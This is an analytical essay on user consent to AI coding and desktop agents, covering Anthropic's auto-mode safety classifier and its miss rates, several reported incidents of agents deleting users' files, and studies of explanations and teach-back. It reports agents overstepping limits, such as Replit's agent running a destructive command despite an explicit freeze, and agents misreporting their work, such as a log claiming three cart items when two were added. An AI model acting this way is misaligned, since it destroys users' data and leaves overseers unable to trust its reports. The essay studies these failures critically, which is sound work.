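The same arithmetic weakens the claim in Anthropic's August article that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. As evidence, the article reports that about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May at Gusto, a payroll company, had included a block. If a typical session contained 25 actions, false alarms alone would produce at least one block in nearly 10 percent of sessions.

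Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions. The quick first check alone missed 6.6 percent of the overreach cases and blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions. Adding the second check cut false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. Anthropic made this choice for its users. Many would have chosen the same, but someone whose only copy of a manuscript is in the folder might not have.

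In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. In one case, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In others, it treated one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. The parents at Alder Hey similarly complained that their consent had been treated as permission to remove organs. Anthropic says it has found no change to the classifier's instructions that fixes the problem without doing more harm than good.

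Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious unrequested harm, on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Unlike the experiment, this comparison covers harm in real work, but users chose their own mode. Because Anthropic advised careful human review for high-stakes systems, the manual sessions may have involved riskier work.

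Anthropic calls the classifier a substantial improvement for people who skip all permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. The August experiment suggests that the second group is small.

### From an option to the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on March 24 as an opt-in preview and recommended it only for isolated environments. It warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when it lacked context or the user's intent was ambiguous. Auto mode became available to all Claude Code users on July 10. On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*. People who had already chosen a different default might see a single prompt asking whether to switch.

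According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, later versions of Claude Code start in auto mode in the terminal and in a popular code editor, whatever the user's plan. The same page recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. All code is unfamiliar to a non-programmer, so if she took this advice literally, she would spend her time answering prompts she can't read.

On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans. According to its *Release notes* for September 16, Anthropic had already begun making Claude Cowork's abilities available from any conversation on the Pro and Max plans. A person who asks for a spreadsheet may therefore start an agent without having chosen either an agent product or its reviewer.

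Anthropic also tested auto mode in its other products, but it notes that the figures in its August article apply specifically to Claude Code, so they cover only programming. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan that compared automated review with two other approval methods. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions.

### Consent to the reviewer instead of the action

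A user who no longer approves each action might still give informed consent to the arrangement as a whole. There is a good case that this would be better consent than a click on a raw command. She can be told in plain words that a model checks each action, stops those that look dangerous, and sometimes gets it wrong. She can consider this once, before she starts a task. She also no longer has to inspect commands, which she could never do, and only has to say what she wants done.

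Medicine accepts waivers that the patient can take back, and a user of auto mode can likewise switch back to manual approval. In *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, an April 2026 newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz argued more practically that auto mode was not entirely safe, but neither was clicking yes mostly without thinking, as many people had been doing. Replacing their meaningless approval with a competent check takes no real consent away from them.

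Most users won't have agreed to anything. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) explains that he had switched the mode on himself in June, knowing what it did and accepting the blame if it went wrong. He notes that a default also applies to people who never thought about it. A notice on the screen and an unused menu may satisfy Anthropic's own rules and so count as effective consent. But autonomous authorization requires a person to authorize something intentionally, and people don't do that just by starting a new conversation.

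Even regular users may not know what they have handed over to auto mode. In *Claude code 新手篇 8.5*, part of a beginners' guide in Chinese, timwei (2026) describes a night when auto mode stopped Claude from searching the computer for stored passwords. The writer used the mode every day but realised only then that they could hardly say what it was blocking.

Anthropic's October announcement tells users that safe actions go ahead and risky ones are blocked, but does not mention mistakes. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* warns that no defence is perfect and that "no mode replaces your judgment". It advises users to watch closely or return to manual approval when money, messages or important files are involved. Neither document mentions the 17 percent. A doctor who told a patient only that no operation is perfect would have trouble meeting the *Montgomery* standard.

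The guide does list some actions that Claude won't take in the browser in any mode, including purchases and permanent deletions. Fixed limits like these make consent easier, because the user knows the worst case without estimating how often a model errs. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, objected to auto mode in March on similar grounds. He distrusts protections that rely on AI because they don't behave the same way every time, and wants agents to run in a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules.

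Users give something close to informed consent to automated review when they turn it on after learning what it checks, how often it misses problems and what it can never allow. Users who find it already switched on may well be safer than when they were clicking Allow, but they haven't given that consent.

### Who can say what the user wants

Wang and colleagues doubt that a model can take over approval, because only people can supply human intent. They argue that the reviewing model has only the user's request to go on, and requests are rarely precise enough to settle whether a particular action is authorized. Some of the missing information is only in the user's head, where even a very capable model can't get it. An attacker who can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate a second model that reviews its actions. A rule the user writes herself, such as one that lets the agent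 read a single folder, expresses her intent directly, so no model has to guess it.

Wang and colleagues' last argument is that the industry agrees. Among 21 products, as of April 2026, they found none that relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent, and they wrote that none trusted a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That count is out of date because auto mode, whose classifier checks whether the user authorized an action, is now the default in one of those products. OpenAI's Codex offers a similar option called Auto-review. Auto mode was already available as a preview in late March. They may have left it out because it falls back on the user after repeated blocks, but in ordinary use the model now decides.

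The other arguments are nearly as strong without this one, since companies can all make the same mistake. Anthropic's design partly addresses the concern about manipulation by keeping web pages and files away from the classifier. The argument about missing information remains stronger. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from misjudging what the user had authorized, and a more capable model would still not know that the woman needs her lease.

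But the same argument counts against permission prompts. Wang and colleagues treat approval as a direct expression of intent, but 910 testers approved a command that presumably none of them wanted. Clicking to approve a command expresses what someone wants only if she knows what the command will do. The researchers reply that human participation should be improved rather than removed.

One of their proposals would suit people who can't read code. Before the agent starts, a model would look for ambiguities in the request and ask the user about them, while she is still thinking about the task. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 percent of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. For the downloads folder, it would be enough to ask the user whether it contains any documents she wants to keep.

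## Deletions by agents after a user granted access

Even a plainly worded permission request does not protect files if the agent then does something the request didn't mention. In February 2026, Nick Davidov, an investor, asked Claude Cowork to organize his wife's desktop. By his account, the agent asked for permission to delete temporary Office files, and he gave it. A script then removed a folder holding 15 years of her photographs, which he later recovered through Apple's iCloud storage service.

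### What Davidov reported

Nearly everything public about the incident comes from Davidov's own posts on X. dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files* gives the fullest account of the approval. Cowork had already started work when it proposed deleting some files it had identified as temporary, and Davidov agreed. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that more than 15,000 photos were lost and quotes his explanation that Cowork "tried renaming and accidentally deleted a folder". Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes a screenshot in which Claude admitted that its script had run `rm -rf` on "what it thought was a separate empty folder".

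The admission is useful evidence, but it can be wrong because a language model generates an account of its past actions in the same way as any other text. None of these reports includes the commands that Cowork ran, the exact wording of the prompt or a comment from Anthropic. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* dates the event to February 7 and treats it as an allegation, but cites only the NDTV article, so it adds no independent confirmation.

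The accounts also disagree on some details. NDTV reports that Time Machine, Apple's backup program, failed to recover the photos, while dev.ua reports that nobody had set it up on that computer. In the database's summary, Davidov asked the agent to delete the temporary files, but in dev.ua's version the agent proposed deleting them. The difference matters because Anthropic's launch announcement, *Cowork* (2026), warned that Claude could delete local files "if it's instructed to". If dev.ua is right, Davidov agreed to the agent's suggestion rather than giving an instruction.

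Landymore calls the user a developer, while NDTV and dev.ua call him a venture capitalist, and he may well be both. According to dev.ua, he had told Business Insider a few months earlier that his fund had replaced its analysts with AI agents, so he was not new to them. The case is therefore poor evidence of how non-programmers behave. But the question he answered didn't require any programming knowledge, and he lost the photos despite his experience with agents.

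Recovering the files took some luck. They weren't in the Trash, and iCloud had already synced the change, so they were missing there too. Apple's support staff pointed the user to an iCloud Drive feature that keeps removed files for 30 days. He had plenty of time because Claude had reported its mistake immediately, but someone who noticed the missing folder two months later would have been too late.

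### What the approval covered

Word and Excel create small temporary files while a document is open and normally remove them afterwards. Anyone can understand that deleting the leftovers is harmless. If a researcher had asked Davidov before he clicked what would happen, he would probably have answered that some leftover files would disappear. He would have understood the request correctly but been wrong about what the agent would do.

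In O'Neill's terms, the gap between what was consented to and what was done is wider here than at Alder Hey, where the consent was for tissue and organs are a kind of tissue. Family photographs are not temporary Office files under any description, so Davidov's consent did not cover deleting them.

The script could plausibly have gone ahead without his consent in two ways. His click may have allowed any deletion for the rest of the task. When Michael and Roesner tested Cowork a few months later, its request to delete files similarly covered a whole folder. Alternatively, the software may have shown no prompt for the script because it did not recognise a renaming script as a deletion. Either way, the words "temporary Office files" described the agent's plan but did not restrict the script. To restrict it, the software would have had to turn those words into a list of files and refuse to delete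 anything else.

In the script's command, `rm` deletes, `-r` extends the deletion to a folder and everything inside it, and `-f` suppresses any request for confirmation. A Mac also has the command `rmdir`, which removes a folder only if it is empty and otherwise stops with an error. If the script had used `rmdir`, the assumption about the folder would still have been wrong, but the command would have failed instead of deleting the photos.

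Nobody has published an explanation of how a folder of 15,000 photos was mistaken for a separate, empty one. A difference between operating systems may be the cause. By default, a Mac treats "Photos" and "photos" as the same name, whereas Linux treats them as different names. In January, Willison (2026) found in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* that Cowork ran its commands in a Linux virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the Mac, with the user's folder attached. A script that created "Photos" and then deleted "photos" would work as intended on an ordinary Linux disk but destroy the collection on a Mac. This is a guess, but it shows how an experienced programmer could read such a script and approve it.

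Better wording would not have helped much either. If Cowork had paused before the deletion command and described it honestly, the prompt would presumably have described removing an empty folder, because Claude had mistaken the folder for an empty one. Most people would readily approve that. A description written by the model that made the error is likely to repeat it. A simple program that counted the files in the folder would not have relied on Claude's assumption, and it could have shown the warning "this folder contains 15,000 files," which anyone can understand.

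The request also used the word "delete", which has two meanings on a home computer. When people delete a file by hand, it usually goes to the Trash and they can recover it, but a script that deletes a file with `rm` skips the Trash. Anthropic blurs this difference in its advertising by offering desktop organization as an example of what Cowork can do and telling users that it moves files "the same way you would". Permanent deletion is a material risk by the *Montgomery* standard, and a person who has always deleted files by hand has no reason to expect it from an agent.

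Finally, Davidov was answering for someone else's files. Cranor advises designers to ask a person only if that person knows something the software doesn't. Here that person was his wife, who presumably knew where her photos were and which folders she cared about. A spouse can't normally consent to surgery for a competent adult, but a computer accepts a click from whoever is at the keyboard. Offices have the same problem on a larger scale. According to Anthropic's documentation for a company-managed version of the app, users can attach folders on network drives, and in a folder with full access the agent can change every file the user's account can reach. On a shared drive, many of those files belong to colleagues who will never see the prompt.

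### Two deletions in 2025 and three in 2026

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a company whose customers build software by describing what they want, deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. Landymore describes him as a "vibe coding" business owner, meaning that he let the AI write the code. By Lemkin's account, he had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. It ran a destructive command anyway and erased live records on more than a thousand executives. Lemkin hadn't approved anything, so the failure was in enforcing his refusal rather than in obtaining his consent.

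The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. That error is a good reason to be careful with Claude's explanation of the lost photos. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Neither remedy requires the customer to read a command or answer another prompt. Separating the databases makes the accident much harder to repeat, even if the customer doesn't know they are separate.

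Later that year, a user of Google Antigravity, a tool for building software with agents, lost the contents of a whole drive. Landymore calls the user a programmer and reports that the agent was supposed to delete a cache of temporary data. The agent ran its delete command on the top level of the drive instead of the project's cache folder. The user told The Register that he was a photographer and graphic designer, and he had been building a small program to sort his pictures. His Turbo setting let the agent run commands without asking. Google said it was investigating.

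Unlike Davidov and Lemkin, he had chosen to work without approval prompts. But a prompt might not have saved his files. The command looked like a normal one for clearing a cache, and the only sign of trouble was that its file path was much too short, which a designer in a hurry could easily have missed.

Agents built on newer models have made similar mistakes. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude in November to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes. He returned from lunch to find that it had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. He recovered them because Dropbox, his online storage service, keeps earlier versions of files. Nobody has disclosed which Claude product he was using, and Cross does not mention any approval, so we can't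 tell whether an approval prompt failed or never appeared.

Cross also describes a developer who, in September, told Claude Code to change only a copy of his files and not to touch the originals. By the developer's unverified account, the agent deleted about 48,000 original files in 103 seconds. The copy apparently contained a directory junction, a Windows feature that links one folder to another, so deleting files through the copy deleted the originals. In a third case, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, Claude mistook a developer's home folder for a temporary backup and deleted it.

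In at least four of these incidents, the agent was trying to do something a user might want, such as clearing a cache, removing an empty folder or deleting a temporary backup, but its command had the wrong target. A prompt describing the agent's intention would have been easy to understand, and the user would have had good reason to press Allow. Whether the command was safe depended on which files it would reach, and in some of these cases the agent itself was wrong about that.

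These cases reached the news partly because the victims had an audience. Neither they nor the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected can show how often agents delete the wrong files.

### How Cowork now asks about folders and deletion

Cowork has changed a lot since February, when it was a preview. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes a permission to use a folder and a separate permission to delete. The user connects the folders she wants Claude to work in, and Claude's file tools can read and change files only there. Before Claude permanently deletes anything, she sees a prompt and must select "Allow". Anthropic writes that this allows Claude to "perform deletion tasks", but doesn't specify whether it covers particular files or everything in the folder. Michael and Roesner's tests suggest that it covers everything in the folder.

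A separate setting controls how often Claude asks about other actions, such as using a connected email account:

| Mode | What happens before an ordinary action |
|---|---|
| Manual | Claude asks, and the user chooses Allow or Deny |
| Auto | An automated check reviews most actions and blocks those it finds unsafe |
| Skip | Claude does not ask, and nothing checks the action |

Users can make exceptions for individual tools. A tool set to "Always allow" runs in Auto mode without the automated check, unless its maker has marked it as destructive. The strictest setting, "Always ask", covers only the tool it is applied to, and Anthropic warns that Claude may be able to get the same information through a different tool without asking.

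Anthropic has narrowed its promise about deletion. An earlier version of *Use Claude Cowork safely* said that Claude always asks before permanently deleting files, "in any mode". The newer version says that Claude asks "by default", and it excludes computer use, in which Claude operates the screen, mouse and keyboard directly. Computer use is also not limited to the connected folders. Claude asks before using each application, but once the user has approved one, Claude can open, change or delete files through it. The newer wording is more accurate, but a user who remembers the older promise, or who has read on the product page that deleting anything needs her approval, will expect a prompt that may not appear.

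Since October 6, new tasks on Anthropic's individual plans have run on its servers instead of on the user's computer. Claude's scripts run in a temporary environment there and reach local files through the desktop app, which checks each use against the user's permissions. Like other kinds of isolation, this does little to protect files in a connected folder. If the user has allowed Claude to delete files there, the check would not catch a deletion aimed at the wrong subfolder.

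Anthropic still gives the sound advice it gave at launch, to use a separate working folder and keep backups. Either precaution would probably have spared Davidov most of his trouble. But his request was almost exactly the one Anthropic suggests in its example of organizing a desktop. That example encourages people to grant access to the whole desktop instead of a separate folder, and it lists rules about what to keep, archive or delete as optional.

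Anthropic's advice on supervision has a similar problem, because it depends on the user watching and reacting in time. The company tells users that they "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command" and should instead watch for unexpected patterns, such as Claude opening files they never mentioned, and stop the task if something feels wrong. That is more realistic than asking a sales manager to read shell commands. But Anthropic also presents Cowork as a way to describe an outcome, "step away" and return to finished work. Baude was at lunch, and the developer in September reportedly lost more than 450 files a second, so he could have watched the screen the whole time and still been too slow to stop it.

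### Who is responsible after a mistaken approval

In its safety guide, Anthropic tells users that they are still responsible for everything Claude does for them, from the messages it sends and the purchases it makes to the data it reads or changes. How much legal force this has depends on the contract and the country. The moral question is whether clicking Allow should shift the blame for a deletion to the user. The press also disagreed about blame, with Landymore's headline calling Davidov a blundering husband and NDTV's attributing the deletion to Claude.

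Anthropic has a reasonable case that it shouldn't be held responsible for every lost file. Only the user knows which files are irreplaceable, and she chooses which folders Claude can access. She can first copy them to another disk, which takes a few minutes and protects against every kind of mistake. Anthropic warned at launch that Claude might misinterpret instructions and delete files, and recommended precautions. A software maker held responsible for every lost file might also add more prompts to protect itself, and people already click through the ones they have.

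But that case supports holding the user responsible for opening the folder, not for what happens inside it afterwards. A patient who signs a consent form accepts the risks the surgeon has described, but her signature doesn't excuse the surgeon for removing the wrong organ. Davidov similarly accepted that some temporary files would be deleted, and arguably accepted a general risk by giving a preview product access to a folder full of photos. The click added nothing to that general risk, because the prompt, as he described it, was about something else.

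Responsibility should also follow control. Anthropic concedes that users can't check every command, so it is hard to justify treating them afterwards as if they had. When Cowork launched, the company advised users to look out for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection", meaning hidden instructions planted by an attacker. Willison objected the same day that it wasn't fair to ask this of people who don't program. The launch advice to give Claude "very clear guidance" about deletion has the same weakness. Lemkin and the developer in September both gave very clear instructions, and these didn't prevent the deletions.

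The agent's maker, unlike the user, can correct a fault once for everyone. It can have scripts use a command that cannot delete a folder with files in it, send deleted files to the Trash, or hold changes back until the user has seen them. Replit's response to Lemkin shows that a company can make such changes quickly after an embarrassing case. If users carry all the responsibility, companies have less reason to act before such a case occurs.

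It is probably fair to hold the user responsible for the access she grants, provided someone has told her plainly what the agent could do with it, and to hold the maker responsible when the agent goes beyond what she approved. The Antigravity user's case falls in between, because he turned off the prompts that would have let him object, but he had only asked the agent to clear a cache.

Dividing responsibility between the user and the maker leaves out Davidov's wife, whose photographs were deleted. The reports don't mention whether she had agreed to the tidying, and nothing in them suggests that she accepted Anthropic's conditions or saw the prompt. Her husband could take responsibility for his own losses by clicking Allow, but he couldn't accept hers for her. He wrote that she forgave him before he had worked out how to get the photographs back.

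## Plain-language explanations of code and agent activity

Explaining an unreadable command in ordinary words helps the approver only if the explanation is true, or if the approver can tell when it isn't. Language models can explain most commands in seconds, and Claude Code already has a keyboard shortcut for this. But Davidov approved a plainly worded request, and his wife's photographs still disappeared.

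### Where the explanation comes from

An explanation can come from the agent requesting approval, from a second model that reads the command independently, or from a record of what the command did in a trial run on a copy of the files. The table gives a hypothetical explanation from each source for the command in the downloads example, `find ~/Downloads -type f -mtime +180 -delete`.

| Source | Possible explanation | What the approver can check |
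|---|---|---|
| The agent | "Removes old installers from Downloads" | Whether she asked for this |
| A second model | "Permanently deletes every file in Downloads and its subfolders that has not changed for about six months" | Whether this rule fits her request and agrees with the agent's description |
| A trial run | "Deletes 214 files, including Lease.pdf" | Whether she wants to keep any of these files |

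An agent's explanation describes what it was trying to do, which may not be what the command does. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who used an agent to order a pizza and some side dishes. The agent's log recorded three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Programmers are vulnerable to this too, since Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners often understand agents mainly through what they can see.

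A second model did not write the command, so it is less likely to treat every old file as an installer. If its description differs from the agent's, the approver can press Deny without knowing which is right. She learns less when the descriptions agree, because both models may have missed the same problem and both may lack information about what is in the folder. A second model could also look for decisions the agent made without telling the user. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of this ability, in which the model must also find evidence that lets the user verify its report.

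A trial run doesn't depend on any model's interpretation of the command, and the woman can recognise her lease in a list of files. But 214 file names are a lot to read, and summarising them in a short, trustworthy statement is a separate design problem. Software also can't rehearse a payment or an email to a client in the same way.

Explanations written by models may also be harder to read than they need to be. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) counted features that earlier research had linked to reading difficulty, but did not test readers. All nine recent models they studied used more rare word combinations than human writers, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one. One model told a user in a coding session that "every behavioral test was verified red against the original". Claude Opus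 5.5 scored better than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons, so developers may be able to fix the problem.

### Turning code back into words

In *What It Wants Me To Say*, Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of English translations of code with spreadsheet users. A user typed a request, and OpenAI's Codex model, a predecessor of today's agent of the same name, wrote Python code to carry it out. The system ran the code without showing it and put the result in the spreadsheet. It then used fixed rules to translate the code into numbered English steps, which the user could edit and submit as a new request.

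In the researchers' example, a journalist has a table of astronauts and asks the system to "calculate average mission length". Some cells in the new column are empty. The translated steps show that the system divided each astronaut's hours in space by the number of times "STS", the label for space shuttle flights, appeared in the list of missions, so astronauts who flew on other craft had a mission count of zero. The journalist can see the mistake without reading Python, and she corrects the step to count the commas in the list and add one.

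The translation exposed this mistake by describing the code literally. A description of what the code was meant to do would have hidden it, because the code was meant to calculate the average mission length.

Half of the 24 participants saw these translations. The other half used a version that instead encouraged good habits, such as breaking a task into steps. Everyone completed all three tasks, and the two groups took about the same time. People with translations were better at recognising a partly correct answer and building on it. One participant saw immediately that the system had counted Super Bowls by host city instead of by winner.

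Participants also said the translations increased their trust in the results, but the study did not measure whether they also trusted wrong results more. They could see each result and try again without harm, whereas someone approving a deletion has to decide before it happens. Only 10 of the 24 participants had little or limited programming experience.

Liu and colleagues translated code to teach people how to phrase requests, not to explain the code, so each translation also had to work as a command. When they fed translations back into the system, the new code produced the same output about 85 percent of the time. This figure measures how reliably the model could reproduce the code's output from the translations, not how well people understood them.

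Literal translation would help less with a command such as `python3 setup.py`, because a rule-based translator could only turn it into something like "run the program in setup.py".

Later research on describing code in ordinary language has often tested people who can program. *NaturalEdit* (2025) presents a tool for changing code by editing a description of it, and all 20 people in its study had web development experience. *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026) describes documentation meant to be equivalent to the code, which was tested with 11 developers. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) reports that a model's changes to a program can be easier to interpret when people can edit by direct manipulation as well as by describing what they want.

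Even people who can program may learn little from an agent's explanations. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code, showed each change as a diff and summarised its work. Others used a chatbot that gave only short generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent's users completed more of the task but did much worse on questions about their own code, and those who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less. The diffs and summaries did not make up for not having written the code. However, the study had no group that used an agent without summaries, so it doesn't show whether the summaries helped.

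### Business users and explained code

No published study seems to have tested whether non-programmers can predict what a shell command will do after reading an explanation of it. Yan's experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), tests a different remedy, permission rules that users write themselves. The closest test of explanations is *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025), whose 28 participants worked in marketing, sales and business development and had no professional experience of programming or data science.

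Participants judged eight analyses of a fictional television company's sales. They read an explanation of what the AI's code had done and found, but never saw the code. The researchers checked every explanation by hand and corrected any that misdescribed the code. They warned participants that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus to those who found the most. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before criticising it.

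They still missed serious flaws. In the first group of ten, only one person noticed many of the flaws, and nobody noticed some of the serious ones. In one task, the AI was asked how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Only five of the ten objected to that, although doing so required no technical knowledge.

The researchers then tried other formats with 18 new participants. Eight of the nine people who saw the explanation divided into clear steps noticed the pricing flaw, compared with only four of the nine who also saw two alternative methods for each step. On half of the tasks, however, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws. The groups were too small to settle which format is best, but the pricing task suggests that short steps help and technical additions can distract.

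Participants noticed mistakes in the explanation more often than omissions. Most did not object when an analysis of sales peaks ignored holidays, although people in marketing know that holidays affect sales. The woman with the downloads folder has the same difficulty, because she has to think of a lease that the explanation doesn't mention. Some participants asked for concrete data instead of descriptions of methods, and one chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results".

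Approving a deletion may be easier than judging a statistical analysis, because a folder's owner doesn't have to evaluate a method if she can see the file names. Non-programmers might therefore do better with a well-explained command than these participants did. They might also do worse, because Virk and Liu gave people accurate explanations and good reasons to be suspicious, and an ordinary permission prompt may provide neither.

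### When an explanation persuades instead of informing

An explanation can make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people online either to judge whether reviews were positive or to answer questions from a law school admission test. An AI about as accurate as the participants recommended an answer and showed its confidence. Some participants also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that supported the recommendation, and for the law questions it was a short written argument.

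The explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy. They tended to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, because they made people more likely to accept its answer in both cases. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because the AI's mistakes there were obvious to most people. For the law questions, the researchers had written a plausible argument for every answer, including the wrong ones. An agent can similarly give a plausible reason for deleting the wrong folder.

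Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found conditions in which explanations do help. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. In five studies with 731 participants, people had to find the correct exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted, which is equivalent to the unsafe approval rate.

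Highlighting the AI's route through the maze made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in large ones, which were hard to solve alone. Giving the same route as written directions ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, because the directions took so much effort to follow. In a small follow-up, the highlighting changed colour where the AI's route went through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. People were also more careful when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

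Shell commands are very hard for a non-programmer to check, so a good explanation could help her a great deal. But a step-by-step account in English may still take a lot of work to check, because she would have to work out which of her files each step affects. Software could highlight problems in the command for her, but only those it can recognise. For example, it can detect that a command leaves the project folder, but not that she needs a particular document.

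Another advantage of the maze explanations was that a wrong answer always came with a route that visibly crossed a wall. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues show what can happen when the explanation repeats the AI's mistake instead. They ran three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser, with 12 people in each. All the participants worked at a large technology company and were somewhat familiar with agents, so they were not typical office workers.

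In the first study, participants used the agent's ordinary display, a long list of actions with summaries and screenshots. One task was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for a family visiting an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one, and only three of the participants noticed.

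The second study compared three shorter displays of finished tasks. Participants recognised 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart may encourage that impression by making the process look orderly.

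The final study tested a new interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence in the agent's record. Each participant judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with the new one, and two answers in each set were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the researchers' published averages.

| | Ordinary display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
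| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when a person found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer, out of 7 | 5.0 | 4.7 |

People found errors faster with the new interface but did not find more of them. With the ordinary display, people who accepted a wrong answer were less sure of themselves than people who accepted a right one, which was a useful warning sign. With the new interface, the two groups were about equally sure. The study had so few participants that the true effect on confidence could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

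The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to this false confidence. They had prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. The checklist made the agent's account quicker to read but did not make its errors easier to see.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also finds that confidence is a poor guide to success at finding defects. Its 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output but often did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence hardly changed from task to task, although their success varied a lot.

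These results suggest that an explanation helps when it makes checking easy and looks different if something is wrong. The highlighted mazes met both conditions. The highlighted reviews often met neither, because people still had to read the review to check the AI's choice, and the highlighting supported whatever the AI had chosen. The new Magentic-UI interface made checking easier but could display a mistake as a success. An agent's one-sentence description of its own command has the same weakness, while a list of files from a trial run changes whenever the command would delete something different.

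The agent's assumptions are also worth showing. Participants praised them, and some used them to find errors. A non-programmer can judge many assumptions better than the agent can. For example, she knows whether she lives in the state where a museum offers a residents' discount. For the downloads folder, the assumption would be "You no longer need anything that has not changed for six months", and the woman would know it is false.

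### Asking patients to explain it back

Clinicians use teach-back to check whether an explanation has worked. They ask the patient to repeat it in her own words, correct any misunderstanding and ask again if necessary. Seely, Higgs and Nigh (2022), in *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, recommend opening with a sentence such as "I want to make sure I explained correctly". This presents the question as a test of the explanation, so the patient doesn't feel tested.

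The usual alternative is to ask whether the patient has any questions. *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, a study of consent to medical research, cites the objection that people can't easily judge whether they have understood. Clinicians also overestimate how often they check. In the same study, 88 percent of research staff said they confirmed that participants had understood, but an earlier analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions found no such confirmation in nearly 83 percent of them.

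*The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and colleagues, 2022) reports a small randomized trial in which 34 volunteers played patients considering gallbladder surgery. Everyone heard the same script about the operation. Student doctors then asked half of the volunteers for questions and used teach-back with the other half. On a ten-question true-or-false quiz, the teach-back group averaged 8.35 correct answers and the other group 7.38. The teach-back conversations lasted almost nine minutes, 147 seconds longer than the others.

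The gain is modest and only just reached statistical significance. The teach-back group also heard the key points again when the doctor corrected their mistakes, so repetition may explain part of the gain. The volunteers had no illness to worry about and took the quiz immediately afterwards. Larger reviews that Seely and colleagues summarise also found that teach-back improves patients' knowledge, but the evidence that it improves their health is mixed. One analysis found 45 percent fewer hospital readmissions within 30 days, but it had a high risk of selection bias. Two studies of heart failure found no such reduction.

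Virk and Liu's participants also had to restate what they had read, but this did not make them reliable critics. Nobody corrected their restatements, so the task lacked the other half of teach-back. Even a perfect restatement would have shown only that they understood the AI's method, not that they could see what was wrong with it. Davidov, for example, could have passed a teach-back test on temporary Office files.

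### A teach-back question before a deletion

A teach-back question for a permission prompt should therefore be about the effect of the command, and the correct answer should come from a trial run instead of the agent's description. Before the downloads command runs, the software could show this:

"We want to check that we explained this clearly. After this step, where will Lease.pdf be?"

- Still in its folder
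- In the Trash, where I can restore it
- Permanently deleted
- I'm not sure

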